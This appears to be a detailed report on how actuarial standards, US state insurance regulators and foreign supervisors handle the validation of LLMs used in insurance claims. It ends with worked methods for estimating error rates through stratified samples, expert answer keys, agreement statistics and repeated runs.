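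Reconciling an LLM's output with earlier runs requires a baseline for random variation, because the output can change when nothing else has. Suppose an insurer runs its current system twice on the same 500 files and the suggestions differ on 10. It then runs a new model on those files, and the suggestions differ from the current system's on 45. Random variation probably accounts for about 10 of those differences and the new model for about 35. The counts don't show which differences have which cause, so someone should read all 45 files.

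Comparing an LLM's decisions with adjusters' past decisions can understate or overstate its accuracy, because adjusters make mistakes too. Suppose the adjusters were right on 95% of past pay-or-deny decisions, the LLM is right on 97%, and the errors are independent. The two would agree on about 92% of files (0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.03), so the insurer might conclude that the LLM is wrong 8% of the time when the true figure is 3%. An LLM that reproduced all the adjusters' decisions, including their mistakes, would agree with them on every file but still be wrong on 5%.

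The standard defines hold-out data as data that the developer deliberately withholds while building a predictive model. An insurer that uses a vendor's LLM did not withhold any data and usually doesn't know what the vendor trained on. Strictly, then, the insurer can't test the model on hold-out data, but I would not dismiss the method entirely.

 

A vendor's training data is unlikely to include private claim files unless the vendor trains on its customers' documents, and it cannot include files created after training ended. The insurer can also keep the staff who write the prompt from seeing the test files. Standard policy wording is often public, so an LLM may still do better on common contracts than on unusual ones, and the test files should include both.

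Analytical tests can catch a suggested payment above the policy limit or a jump in the denial rate, but not a plausible wrong date. Comparing the outputs of two LLMs catches more errors, provided the models don't make the same ones. Suppose each gives a wrong suggestion on 2% of the 200,000 files. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on about 80 files a year. If half of each model's errors are shared, both are wrong on at least 2,000, and the comparison shows agreement. The American Academy of Actuaries notes that a generative AI tool used to validate another may share its blind spots. It also suggests building a simpler, transparent model that approximates the AI's output. That could work for pay-or-deny suggestions, but it is hard to see how it would work for a summary.

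The Academy adds a useful test that is not on the standard's lists, using cases where the right response is "I don't know, human needed". For the life insurer in the earlier example, these would include records that mention a former smoker but don't give a quitting date.

The most important method for LLMs, scoring output against a reference set, is not named on the lists either. Actuaries may still use it because the lists are only examples, but the standard gives no guidance on two decisions that determine the result. The first is what the output should represent. An accurate summary of a fraudulent invoice passes if it should represent the file, but a suggestion based on that invoice may fail if it should represent the correct decision under the policy. The second is how accurate the output must be, because the standard requires only that it "reasonably represents" its subject. One actuary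 could accept material errors in 1% of files and another in 0.1%, a difference of 1,800 files a year, and both could defend their judgment under ASOP No. 1.

### Data quality and risk classification

ASOP No. 23, on data quality, applies most naturally to extraction. As the American Academy of Actuaries describes it, an actuary should make a reasonable effort to establish what each data element means and to identify questionable values and inconsistent relationships. Such a review should catch an LLM's error if it records no injured body parts on a claim that paid for surgery, but will probably miss the error if it records two injured body parts instead of three, because the value looks normal. The Academy also advises actuaries to validate AI-generated data each time they refresh it, because both the inputs and the model may have changed.

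ASOP No. 23 and ASOP No. 56 define data differently, so text can fall under one but not the other. ASOP No. 23 covers numerical, census and classification information but excludes general or qualitative information. ASOP No. 56 defines data more widely, as any facts or information fed to a model. A plumber's letter is therefore data under ASOP No. 56, which requires it to be appropriate for the purpose, but not under ASOP No. 23, which gives more detail on how to check data quality. A date that an LLM extracts from the letter is arguably data under both.

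ASOP No. 12 covers risk classification, the grouping of people or property by expected cost. It calls for characteristics that are related to expected outcomes and can be determined objectively, though the actuary need not prove that they cause those outcomes. The date an applicant quit smoking, taken from a medical record, meets the objectivity test reasonably well. An LLM's 1-to-10 rating of an applicant's overall health does not, especially if the rating changes between runs. However, the standard mainly governs the design and review of risk classes, so it offers little protection when an underwriter uses an LLM to place an applicant in an existing class and an extraction error puts the applicant in the wrong one.

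### Revisions under way

There is no sign of an AI-specific ASOP or a revision of ASOP No. 56. The Actuarial Standards Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists neither among its projects, and the board's announcements up to September 2026 concern subjects such as reinsurance pricing, Medicaid rates and catastrophe losses. The board is revising ASOP No. 41, on actuarial communications, and published a third draft in March 2026, according to its *Ongoing Exposure Drafts*.

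Task forces are also revising ASOP Nos. 1 and 12. The revision of No. 1 could matter for LLMs because that standard defines actuarial services and materiality and explains what counts as "known". A change to any of these would change how broadly No. 56 applies, even if its text stayed the same.

Pressure for something more specific may grow. On December 1, the Society of Actuaries (2026) and MIT FutureTech released the first report of their Foresight Project, on AI and the profession. In *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates*, Rosanes (2026) wrote that the report found governance frameworks built for deterministic models "straining under generative AI outputs". The research was exploratory. Under ASOP No. 56, the strain comes more from having to judge prose than from randomness alone. The standard expressly covers models with random elements, and its non-binding appendix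 recommends a reproducibility check only "if the model allows for such reproducibility".

A detailed AI standard would also become outdated quickly. The board took seven years to adopt ASOP No. 56 after setting up its task force in 2012, and vendors now replace their models several times a year. A non-binding practice note with worked examples of reference sets and error thresholds would be quicker to write and easier to change.

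### Who is bound, and who should be

ASOP No. 1 defines actuarial services as professional services provided by someone "acting in the capacity of an actuary", including advice and findings based on actuarial considerations. It also warns against applying an ASOP beyond its stated scope. If the claims department buys a summarising tool, the IT department installs it, and adjusters use it, no actuarial standard applies to anyone involved.

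If the insurer asks an actuary to evaluate the tool, ASOP No. 56 applies, but only to the extent of that actuary's responsibilities. An actuary who checks the payment calculations has not taken responsibility for the summaries. It is less clear whether the standard applies to an actuary who has moved into management and runs the claims technology team. The American Academy of Actuaries' pension paper suggests treating professional judgment and uncertainty as signs of actuarial work. On that view, summarising a file is not an actuarial service, because the information is already in the file, but estimating how often next year's summaries will be wrong looks much more like one.

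Other countries' standards have a similar limit. In the UK, the Financial Reporting Council's TAS 100 requires models to be fit for purpose, with adequate controls and testing, but it covers technical actuarial work, in which actuarial techniques are central. A standard from the Society of Actuaries in Ireland covers a member's actuarial services even if someone without actuarial training could have performed them. A member therefore can't avoid the standard by calling the work routine, but it still doesn't apply to a claims department with no actuary. The International Actuarial Association, a federation of national bodies, publishes model standards that bind actuaries only where a national body adopts them. It also has an AI task force, whose work the Society of Actuaries (2026) covered in its January bulletin.

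The best argument for involving actuaries more widely is that claims tools affect their work whether or not anyone consults them. Suppose an insurer has historically paid half of each year's claim costs within 12 months, so its actuary doubles the amount paid by then to estimate the total. An LLM speeds up simple claims, and the insurer now pays 60% within 12 months. On claims that will eventually cost $100 million, the actuary sees $60 million paid and projects $120 million. The estimate is $20 million too high because the actuary didn't know about the LLM, even though the LLM's summaries and the actuary's arithmetic are correct. Actuaries are also used to estimating rare errors from samples, and they answer personally for their work under a professional code, which most data scientists and software managers do not.

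There are good reasons to limit reliance on actuaries to validate generative AI. A doctor or an experienced adjuster should judge whether a summary omitted a relevant diagnosis. The American Academy of Actuaries acknowledges that traditional actuarial training provides only some of the knowledge that generative AI requires, and it advises actuaries not to use AI to fill gaps in their own skills. An actuary's sign-off could also give false assurance, because the standard leaves much to judgment and an insurer can define the assignment narrowly. An actuary without authority over the claims department may also be unable to stop it from deploying a bad system.

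Requiring an actuary for every LLM would therefore be hard to justify, but leaving actuaries out of measuring errors wastes the skill they are most likely to have. The hypothetical insurer could have adjusters and doctors determine the correct answers, and have an actuary choose which files to test and estimate the error rate for all 200,000 files. ASOP No. 56 would apply to that estimate, and the insurer would remain responsible for the claims decisions.

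## What insurance regulators ask insurers to show

Actuarial standards do not apply to a claims department that installs an LLM without consulting an actuary, but insurance regulators still oversee its use. US state regulators ask the insurer how it tested a system, regardless of who built it. Like regulators in Europe and Canada, they mostly let the insurer decide how accurate the system has to be.

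### The Model Bulletin

The NAIC's Model Bulletin of December 2023 relies on laws that state regulators already enforce, such as those against unfair discrimination and unfair claims practices. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Insurance* (2025), the Wisconsin Office of the Commissioner of Insurance reminds insurers that these laws apply when AI makes or supports decisions that affect consumers. AI supports a decision, for example, when it writes a summary that an adjuster reads before deciding a claim.

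In the bulletin, the NAIC mainly expects insurers to have a written program for using AI responsibly, which it calls an AI Systems (AIS) Program. The program should cover governance, risk controls, and any systems or data from outside suppliers. Senior management should take responsibility for it and answer to the board. Controls should be stricter where a system could do consumers more harm, where people are less involved in the decision, and where results are harder for the insurer to explain.

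Under the bulletin, insurers should validate and test a system, and retest it as necessary, to check whether its output generalizes to new cases. For example, an insurer can compare the system's performance on unseen data during development with its performance after launch, or measure its performance against expert review. The second method is essentially scoring against a reference set, which ASOP No. 56 does not mention, so on this point the regulators' guidance suits LLMs better than the actuarial standard does. But the bulletin gives no sample size, number of experts per file or acceptable error rate, and it allows insurers to show compliance by other means.

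Other parts of the bulletin fit LLMs less well. Its most detailed expectations, including keeping an inventory, documenting development, and checking for repeatability and drift, concern "predictive models", which find patterns in historical data to predict outcomes. An LLM predicts the next token from patterns in past text, but an insurer could argue that a claim summary isn't the sort of prediction the drafters had in mind. That argument would not excuse the insurer from validating the summaries, because the passage on testing covers any AI system.

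*NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted the bulletin by early 2026. Colorado and New York have their own rules, which include testing for discrimination. *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (Hilton, 2026) describes state regulators as having reached the implementation phase by April 2026.

A state that adopts the bulletin may require little more than a signed form from insurers. Connecticut's version is the Connecticut Insurance Department's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers* (2024). Insurers based in the state must also complete the department's *Artificial Intelligence Certification*, on which they confirm that they have reviewed the bulletin and can tick a box stating that they use no AI systems it covers. An examiner would need to ask more specific questions to learn how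 an insurer tested its claims LLM.

### The Supplement's first questionnaire

The NAIC has drafted questions for regulators to ask insurers about AI in its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, earlier called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Examiners can add the Supplement's four questionnaires, called exhibits, to their existing procedures for market conduct examinations, which cover how an insurer treats its customers, or financial examinations, which cover whether the insurer can meet its obligations. All the exhibits are optional, and regulators can shorten or adapt them.

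In Exhibit A of version 5.0, which the NAIC released at the end of August 2026, the insurer reports how many AI systems it uses in each of 12 named areas of its business, from marketing to reinsurance. It also reports how many it added during a recent period that the regulator chooses. It then reports how many models in those systems have a direct impact on consumers and how many have a material financial impact. Each of these two counts has separate columns for GLMs, generative or agentic models, and all other models.

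The three columns are new in version 5.0 of the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. Staff explain in their summary of changes that the columns will show regulators whether a company uses only one type of AI, which may reduce the need for further questions. The new version also distinguishes a model (the component that learns from data) from a system (the whole arrangement that produces the output).

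Suppose the hypothetical insurer has three AI systems in its claims department. A GLM estimates how much money to hold for open claims, a machine-learning model sends simple claims to fast settlement, and the LLM writes summaries with suggestions. The insurer treats $5 million as the threshold for a material financial impact. Its answers for claims would be:

| Models used in claims | GLMs | Generative or agentic | Other |
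| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With direct consumer impact | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| With material financial impact | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The LLM gets a 0 in the second row because the Supplement defines materiality as the dollar amount above which an examiner's view of the insurer's financial position would change. If 2,000 summaries a year each contain a $2,000 error, the errors total $4 million, and less once overpayments and underpayments offset each other. But under ASOP No. 1, each error is material if it could change an adjuster's decision.

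An examiner who sees the 1 in the first row should ask more, because the count alone gives little information. An LLM that reads 200,000 files a year and one that reads 200 both count as one model.

Whether the insurer enters 1 or 0 depends on whether the LLM suggests a decision. Under the Supplement, a system has direct consumer impact if it automates a decision or "augments" it by suggesting an answer to the person deciding. A system that only provides information "supports" that person. If the insurer deleted the suggestion at the end of each summary, it could argue that the LLM only supports adjusters and enter 0. Adjusters would still read the summary instead of the file, so a diagnosis missing from the summary would do just as much damage.

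An examiner could reply that the definition treats a tool as minor only if it does not "materially affect an outcome for a specific consumer". That seems the better reading, since an omission can decide a claim. But the insurer fills in the form first, and an examiner who sees a 0 there may never question it.

### Governance, high-risk models and data

Exhibit B covers the AIS Program, and the insurer can respond in prose or with a checklist. In the prose version, it describes how it validates the systems it builds and those it buys, how and how often it tests them, and whether the people testing its own systems are independent of the developers. Version 5.0 adds a question about how the insurer ensures that it can explain models that make or recommend decisions.

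For systems that affect consumers directly, the insurer should also describe how it finds and fixes errors, whether a human is involved, whether the volume is high, and whether it cut staff when it introduced the system. The staffing question helps show how much time people have to review each file. Suppose 100 adjusters used to handle the hypothetical insurer's 800 files a day, and 60 do so now. In an eight-hour day, the average time per file has dropped from 60 minutes to 36. The insurer can truthfully report that a human decides every claim, but its adjusters have much less time to open the file behind the summary.

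The checklist version has 16 topics under its main question, such as how the insurer decides whether a system suits its intended use and how it tracks complaints. For each topic, the insurer cites a document by name and page number. This makes the answers easy to verify, but a page number shows only that a policy exists. In the August 2026 presentation, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that two companies can have the same policy and very different practices. He would look for what the company did when monitoring found a problem, and for a case where a reviewer changed or stopped a result. He considered a monitoring dashboard weak evidence if it never leads to any change.

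Exhibit C has the most detailed questions on validation. It lists 15 items for each high-risk model, including the model's purpose and limitations, who developed it, whether the insurer can modify it, and when it was last tested. Nearly everything else about testing falls under a single item, in which the insurer describes how it validated the model before launch, how it monitors performance, and how it tests the output for accuracy, drift (a decline in performance over time) and unfair discrimination.

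There is no separate field for the number of files tested, how experts settled the right answers, or the error rate the insurer would accept. Suppose one insurer reports that it tested 50 summaries and found no material errors, and another reports that it tested 2,000 and found 20. The second insurer has fairly good evidence that its error rate is near 1%. The first insurer's result looks better but is weaker evidence, because if 5% of all its summaries contained a material error, it would still have had about an 8% chance of finding none in 50 (0.95 to the power 50). At 200,000 files a year, a 5% error rate would mean 10,000 bad summaries. Examiners can ask for the missing details if they know that those details matter.

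Exhibit C also focuses on the model. It records the model's name and version number, but not the prompt or the software that retrieves documents, both of which affect an LLM's output. An insurer could rewrite its prompt and still correctly report the same model and version. The instructions allow an insurer to discuss with the regulator whether to answer for the whole system, and answering for the whole system should be the normal choice for an LLM.

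Imsirovic made a similar point with an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute gave models ten times the computing budget on simulated cyberattacks, their performance rose by 59% without any retraining. So a company that approves a model may not have approved everything the model might do in a new setting.

The insurer sets the criteria for "high-risk", so it largely decides which models appear in Exhibit C. Regulators can check its choices by requesting its full list of models and its method for ranking them. In Version 5.0, insurers also report inherent risk, the risk before any controls, so the hypothetical insurer could not rate its LLM as low-risk simply because adjusters review the output. However, the Supplement defines inherent risk as a risk of economic loss or inaccurate financial reporting. This wording comes from financial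 examinations and is poorly suited to a wrongly denied claim.

Another difficulty is that the NAIC defines "Adverse Consumer Outcome" narrowly. A denial, a higher premium or a long delay counts only if it hurts the consumer in a way that violates insurance standards. This sensibly excludes correct denials of claims. But the NAIC's model law on claims practices generally treats a bad act as a violation only if the insurer commits it in conscious disregard of the law, or often enough to suggest a general business practice. One household wrongly denied payment for a frozen pipe might not count, but 132 such denials in a day might, if the LLM misread the same exclusion each time and adjusters followed it. An insurer that logs only legal violations would therefore miss many of the errors it most needs to find early.

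Exhibit D lists 24 types of data, such as income, job history, medical information and aerial images, with space for regulators to add others. For each type, the insurer reports how a model uses it and whether it came from inside the company or from a vendor. This works well for a GLM, which uses only the fields that someone chose to include. An insurer that buys an LLM usually can't say what the vendor trained it on, and can't fully control what the LLM reads. A 300-page injury file may mention the claimant's age, ethnicity, income, family and criminal record, and an LLM that reads the whole file receives all of this. The insurer might therefore have to answer "yes" for half the data types in Exhibit D.

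### The pilot and the later versions

Twelve states tested the Supplement between March and September 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. According to the NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026), they used it in market conduct examinations, financial examinations, financial analyses and more general inquiries. Some states added it to examinations they had already planned, and others sent it as a separate questionnaire. Officials from the 12 states met nearly every week to compare experiences, and the NAIC surveyed the participating companies until the end of September.

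States in the pilot could change the wording of questions or add new ones. This variety helped the drafters find unclear questions, but answers from two states may not be comparable, which makes the pilot a weak measurement of the industry. Regulators also keep the answers confidential, so the pilot is unlikely to yield public figures on how often insurers' LLMs make mistakes.

The NAIC planned to collect comments on version 5.0 of the Supplement for 30 days in September, release version 6.0 in October for another 14 days of comments, and consider version 7.0 for adoption at its Fall National Meeting in November. The parent committee's August minutes also list adoption at that meeting as the NAIC's goal. It is unclear whether the working group kept to this timetable, and therefore what the Supplement's status is as of early December 2026. Version 5.0 remains the best guide to its contents.

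Adoption would have limited effect because the exhibits would still be optional and states have already used drafts in real examinations. The working timeline in the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence Systems Evaluation* (2026) scheduled pilot use to begin in March, eight months before the NAIC would consider adoption.

### The dispute over the Supplement

The trade groups objected mainly to the pilot's terms. In December 2025, eight associations representing life, health and property insurers and reinsurers (ACLI, AHIP, APCIA, BCBSA, CAI, IRI, NAMIC and RAA) sent the NAIC a letter titled *NAIC Big Data and AI (H) Working Group's AI Systems Evaluation Tool*. They called the pilot one-sided because regulators could choose whether to take part and companies could not. They also wrote that it had no fixed end and that regulators could apparently penalise a company for what it disclosed. They wanted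 participation to be voluntary and regulators to promise to use the answers only to improve the tool. The NAIC had run three earlier pilots on those terms, including one in 2014 for insurers' assessments of their own solvency.

The trade groups' letter omits a good argument for their position. An insurer that expects a penalty has a reason to test less or to describe its tests vaguely. The pilot would have taught regulators more about error rates if companies could report bad results without being penalized. But a regulator who learns that an insurer is wrongly denying claims can hardly ignore it just because the information arrived during a pilot.

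*NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that regulators went ahead that month but met some of the requests. They named the participating states, ended the pilot in September and planned two more rounds of comments. The 12 states still decided which companies to include. *What to Do if You Receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's advice published on Mondaq, recommended treating a request partly as a "de facto early exam-style inquiry" that could influence what regulators examine later.

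Trade groups also wanted narrower questionnaires. In *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025), the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) proposed that regulators begin with Exhibit A alone, use Exhibit C only in limited cases and drop Exhibit D, which it considered vague and burdensome. It also wanted a separate tool for financial examinations. ACLI reasonably pointed out that the draft used "AI system" and "AI model" without distinguishing them, and version 5.0 now defines both. Regulators may also accept answers an insurer has already given another state, and an insurer can offer its existing list of AI systems instead of completing Exhibit A.

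In one of its edits, ACLI proposed excluding algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions, on the ground that they are not AI applications. This would have left most LLMs out of the count. The hypothetical insurer's LLM would be left out because an adjuster decides every claim, and the common uses that insurers describe to AM Best (extracting data and summarising files) would generally be left out too. Version 5.0 still covers systems that suggest a decision to a person.

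ACLI also worried that a questionnaire about governance could turn into a list of new duties. Its representative asked for wording to rule this out, and Wisconsin's insurance commissioner, Nathan Houdek, agreed to revise the sentence, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC group nearly set to kick off pilot test*. Version 5.0 states that the questions about a company's program do not create new requirements. This is fair to insurers, but it also means an insurer can leave the validation question almost blank without breaking any rule in the Supplement.

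Mondaq's *Blue Cross Advocates for Less Regulation of AI by States* reported that the Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association sought narrower questions so that its member health insurers would not breach confidentiality agreements with their AI vendors. The Supplement tells regulators to cite the confidentiality protections that apply to examinations, which should resolve part of the conflict. A contract that stops an insurer from showing its regulator how well a claims tool works is arguably a reason not to buy the tool. Alston Privacy reported that the NAIC is separately considering a registry of AI vendors.

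Consumer advocates thought the regulators were asking for too little. *Switching Sides* (Hilton, October 2025) reported their view that the NAIC's effort on AI was "devoid of any guidance" and reflected too close a relationship with the industry. They have the stronger case on validation, because an insurer could answer every question in the Supplement fully and report material errors in 5% of its summaries, yet the Supplement gives no basis for judging whether 5% is too high. An examiner could still act under the law on claims practices, but would have to argue each case from general principles.

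Actuaries could have helped fill this gap. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Exposure Draft of AI Systems Evaluation Tool* (2025) welcomed the draft and the pilot, and particularly praised the flexibility the exhibits give regulators. Its comments were high-level and did not propose how an insurer should measure or report accuracy.

The profession's other main contribution concerned older models. In July 2026, according to the agenda of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), representatives of the Academy, the Society of Actuaries and the Casualty Actuarial Society discussed how GLMs fit into AI governance. Version 5.0, released the following month, treats GLMs as a form of machine learning that needs validation, but counts them in a separate column. This is a good compromise, because a car insurer may have dozens of GLMs, and a single total would obscure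 the one LLM that reads every claim. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* described a widening of the pilot's scope in September.

### New proposals in Connecticut and California

Connecticut may soon go further than the bulletin. Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December that the state had proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims. Insurers would also need mechanisms to halt unauthorized actions by an AI system, which matters mostly for agents that can issue payments or change policies.

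Ongoing testing would be a real change from the bulletin's "as necessary", because a vendor can replace an LLM between annual tests. The time required would depend on the sample. If the hypothetical insurer compared 500 summaries a month with their files, at 15 minutes each, the work would take 1,500 hours a year and cover 3% of its claims. Checking every summary would take 50,000 hours. The proposal would be much weaker if an insurer could satisfy it by rerunning the same 50 easy files every month.

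California is still collecting information. In November its insurance department sent insurers a survey about how they use and govern AI, what role vendors play and how AI affects their operations. Answers are due on 30 December, after a public workshop on 15 December. The results will help the department decide whether it needs new safeguards or guidance, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

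California has also finalised a long-term solvency rule that will require insurers to assess how AI could affect their finances, along with climate change and cyber threats (Insurance Journal, *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers*, 2026). The rule should encourage insurers to consider large failures, such as an AI agent that pays thousands of false claims, but it will do less to protect individual policyholders from small errors.

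### Federal attempts to override state rules

In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Levy (2026) reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that, six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway and Congress had stalled. As of early December 2026, no federal statute had overridden the states' insurance rules on AI, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

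The McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 also gives state insurance law a protection that state rules for most industries lack. Under the Act, a federal statute generally does not displace a state law that regulates the business of insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. A federal law against state AI rules in general could therefore leave insurance rules in force, perhaps without Congress intending it. The protection is strongest for insurance laws, such as those on claims practices, and weaker for general state AI laws that also cover insurers. The Model Bulletin rests almost entirely on existing insurance law, so it is harder to override than a new AI statute would be.

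### European rules

The EU has two sets of expectations, and which one matters more depends on what the LLM does. EIOPA's August 2025 opinion on AI governance explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the EU's AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. The opinion is addressed to national supervisors and covers the hypothetical insurer's property claims tool. The insurer should first assess how much harm the system could do, based on factors such as how many customers it affects and how autonomously it acts. It should then choose proportionate measures for data quality, records, human oversight, explanation and accuracy. EIOPA expects insurers to use performance metrics where appropriate, but sets no minimum score.

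The AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems, which include those that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not list claims handling as high-risk. A tool that extracts facts from an applicant's medical records might be exempt if it only prepares material for an underwriter, but the exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, and evaluating someone's health could easily count as profiling.

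The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, ensure an appropriate level of accuracy, and state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. An insurer that uses the system must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and assess its effect on fundamental rights. Providers of insurance systems assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

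A duty to state accuracy goes further than anything in the Model Bulletin because it requires the provider to give a number. But the provider of an LLM can choose which accuracy figure to report. It could accurately advertise a figure like GPT-5.6 Sol's 95.5% on the individual judgments in *InsClaimBench*, and a buyer would learn very little from it about how many customers' files contain an error. Insurers should therefore ask for accuracy per applicant as well as per fact.

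### The IAIS and Canada's Guideline E-23

The IAIS's July 2025 application paper on the supervision of AI explains how supervisors can apply the association's existing principles to AI. It does not bind insurers directly. Its advice on validation, which resembles EIOPA's, is that insurers should make systems robust, test them in proportion to their risk and continue to monitor them. The paper is most useful in countries whose supervisors have no AI guidance of their own.

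Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, OSFI, has written much more specifically about validation. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk, finalised in September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline's definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine-learning methods. It also includes methods that process data to generate results, so it fairly clearly covers an LLM that makes suggestions on claims. The guideline expects insurers to keep an inventory of their models, give each a risk rating and have people independent of the developers review it. Models with higher risk ratings should be reviewed more closely and more often.

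Canada's Guideline E-23 ties the depth of an insurer's review to the model's risk rating, whether or not an examiner visits. Under the NAIC's approach, the rating mainly affects what the insurer tells the examiner. Neither sets an acceptable error rate, but a Canadian insurer that rates its claims LLM as high-risk and then tests it on 50 files would probably find that decision hard to defend.

### US bank guidance

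Independent review and risk ranking both owe much to US bank regulation. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk known as SR 11-7. It did not bind insurers, but it shaped how many financial companies think about models. Banks were to validate a model by checking whether its design made sense, monitoring it in use and comparing its output with actual outcomes. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough independence and authority to get the model changed.

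The third step, comparing output with outcomes, is hard to apply to LLMs. A bank that predicts 2% of its borrowers will default can later count the defaults, but an insurer has to pay experts to judge claim summaries written by an LLM. The guidance also defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, which clearly covers a credit score but not a page of prose.

The bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, and their new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. An insurer can no longer use the current US bank guidance as a ready-made framework for its claims LLM. Canada wrote its definition broadly enough to include this technology. The US exclusion is understandable if regulators feared that rules for LLMs would soon be obsolete, but it leaves companies without guidance on the models they find hardest to validate.

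Independent validation is worth adopting. If the staff who wrote the prompt also choose the test files, they will probably choose familiar types of claim and report a very low error rate. A separate team could draw 500 files at random, add extra claims for frozen pipes and for back injuries with long medical histories, and have adjusters who have never seen the prompt decide the correct answers. The head of that team would also need the authority to delay the launch, because otherwise the claims department could switch the system on regardless of the results.

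## Measuring error rates before deployment

A validation team that can delay a launch needs a test that shows whether the system is ready. The standard method is to score the system's output against a reference set, a sample of real files with answers agreed by experts. Agreeing on those answers takes far longer than calculating the scores, and teams can easily overestimate how much a small or repetitive sample proves.

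### Defining the task and its errors

The team first writes down what the system is for. The hypothetical insurer's LLM summarises the file and suggests a decision, and each job needs its own score because a correct suggestion can follow a bad summary. The team also has to define a material error by its effect on the claim rather than the size of the mistake, and precisely enough that two adjusters would apply the definition the same way. Dating a burst pipe one day late usually makes no difference, but it can decide the claim if the policy ended that day.

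*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) sets out a theoretical framework for testing software that reads invoices, bank statements and insurance documents. The insurer would rank errors by seriousness and set a maximum rate for each critical type before seeing any results. A team that judged seriousness afterwards, and had found 12 errors against a limit of 10, would be tempted to dismiss two of them as immaterial.

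Lonkar also proves that a high average score cannot guarantee that a critical item is right. If each summary contains 20 facts and the system always gets only the policy's start date wrong, its average accuracy is still 95%. That might meet a minimum average accuracy for launch, but the system would fail a separate limit on wrong dates.

### Drawing the sample

A simple random sample of 1,000 files would consist mostly of easy claims. The team can learn more by dividing the files into groups, called strata, and testing extra files from the difficult ones. Suppose it gets these results:

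| Type of file | Files a year | Files tested | Files with a material error | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary property and car claims | 160,000 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Injury claims with long medical records | 30,000 | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Claims that depend on an exclusion | 10,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% |

The LLM made material errors on 23 files, or 2.3% of the sample. This overstates the insurer's overall error rate, because difficult files make up 60% of the sample but only 20% of the business. Applying each group's error rate to its files for the year gives an estimated 800 + 900 + 400 = 2,100 files with material errors, or about 1.05%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

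The test files should be real files from the insurer's own business, with their bad scans and odd abbreviations left in. Lieberthal and colleagues, who tested only synthetic claims, advise insurers to repeat the validation on their own claims before using such a system.

### Settling the right answers

Two experts should read each file in full, independently and without seeing the LLM's summary. Each should list the facts an adjuster would need and decide the claim. Someone then compares the summary with both lists. If the experts saw the summary first, they would probably overlook facts it omits.

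Adjusters' old summaries contain errors, so they are an unreliable answer key, although using them would save time. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. The standard was strict, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient said. Even so, a model scored against these notes would be penalized for correct output that differed from them.

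Experts also disagree with each other, and a high rate of agreement can hide this. Suppose two adjusters each judge 1,000 summaries. Both find a material error in 20, only one finds an error in another 30, and neither finds one in the other 950. They agree on 97% of the summaries, but if each had marked 35 summaries at random, they would still have agreed on about 93.2%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.97 − 0.932)/(1 − 0.932) = 0.56, which is only moderate. The two clinicians in *OmitEHR* (2026) also disagreed when they reviewed 250 possible omissions from LLM-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one considered 141 of the omissions meaningful, but both considered only 71 meaningful.

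Written rules can help graders agree. Fox and colleagues had pairs of LLMs grade the importance of medical facts. Agreement (kappa) was 0.18 without a written guide and 0.66 with one, though the two tests used different models and facts. Two clinicians also applied the guide, each to a different set of findings. Together they matched the existing grades on 25 of 32 findings and were never off by more than one grade.

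A third expert can settle the remaining disagreements. Lieberthal and colleagues hid the first two reviewers' scores from the third so they would not influence the result. About 60% of the reviewers' disagreements were over borderline cases, such as whether an injury was moderate or major. Lonkar recommends keeping the original answers and allowing "ambiguous" as a final answer. Without that option, the insurer would penalise the model for uncertainty that its own experts share.

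### Running the system and scoring it

The team should run each file several times, because a single run can miss an intermittent error. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each of a set of requests 20 times to test whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, would refuse them. One run matched the majority result 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. Results on claim files may vary more or less than this.

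The insurer should score every run, not the majority answer, unless the live system will also use a majority vote. Suppose the LLM reads 1,000 files three times each. It makes a material error on 10 files every time, on 6 files twice and on 9 files once. That makes 51 errors in 3,000 runs, or 1.7%, which is the rate policyholders will face if the live system reads each file once. A single run would have revealed only about 17 of the 25 problem files. The sample size is still 1,000 because rerunning a file doesn't show how the LLM would handle a different one.

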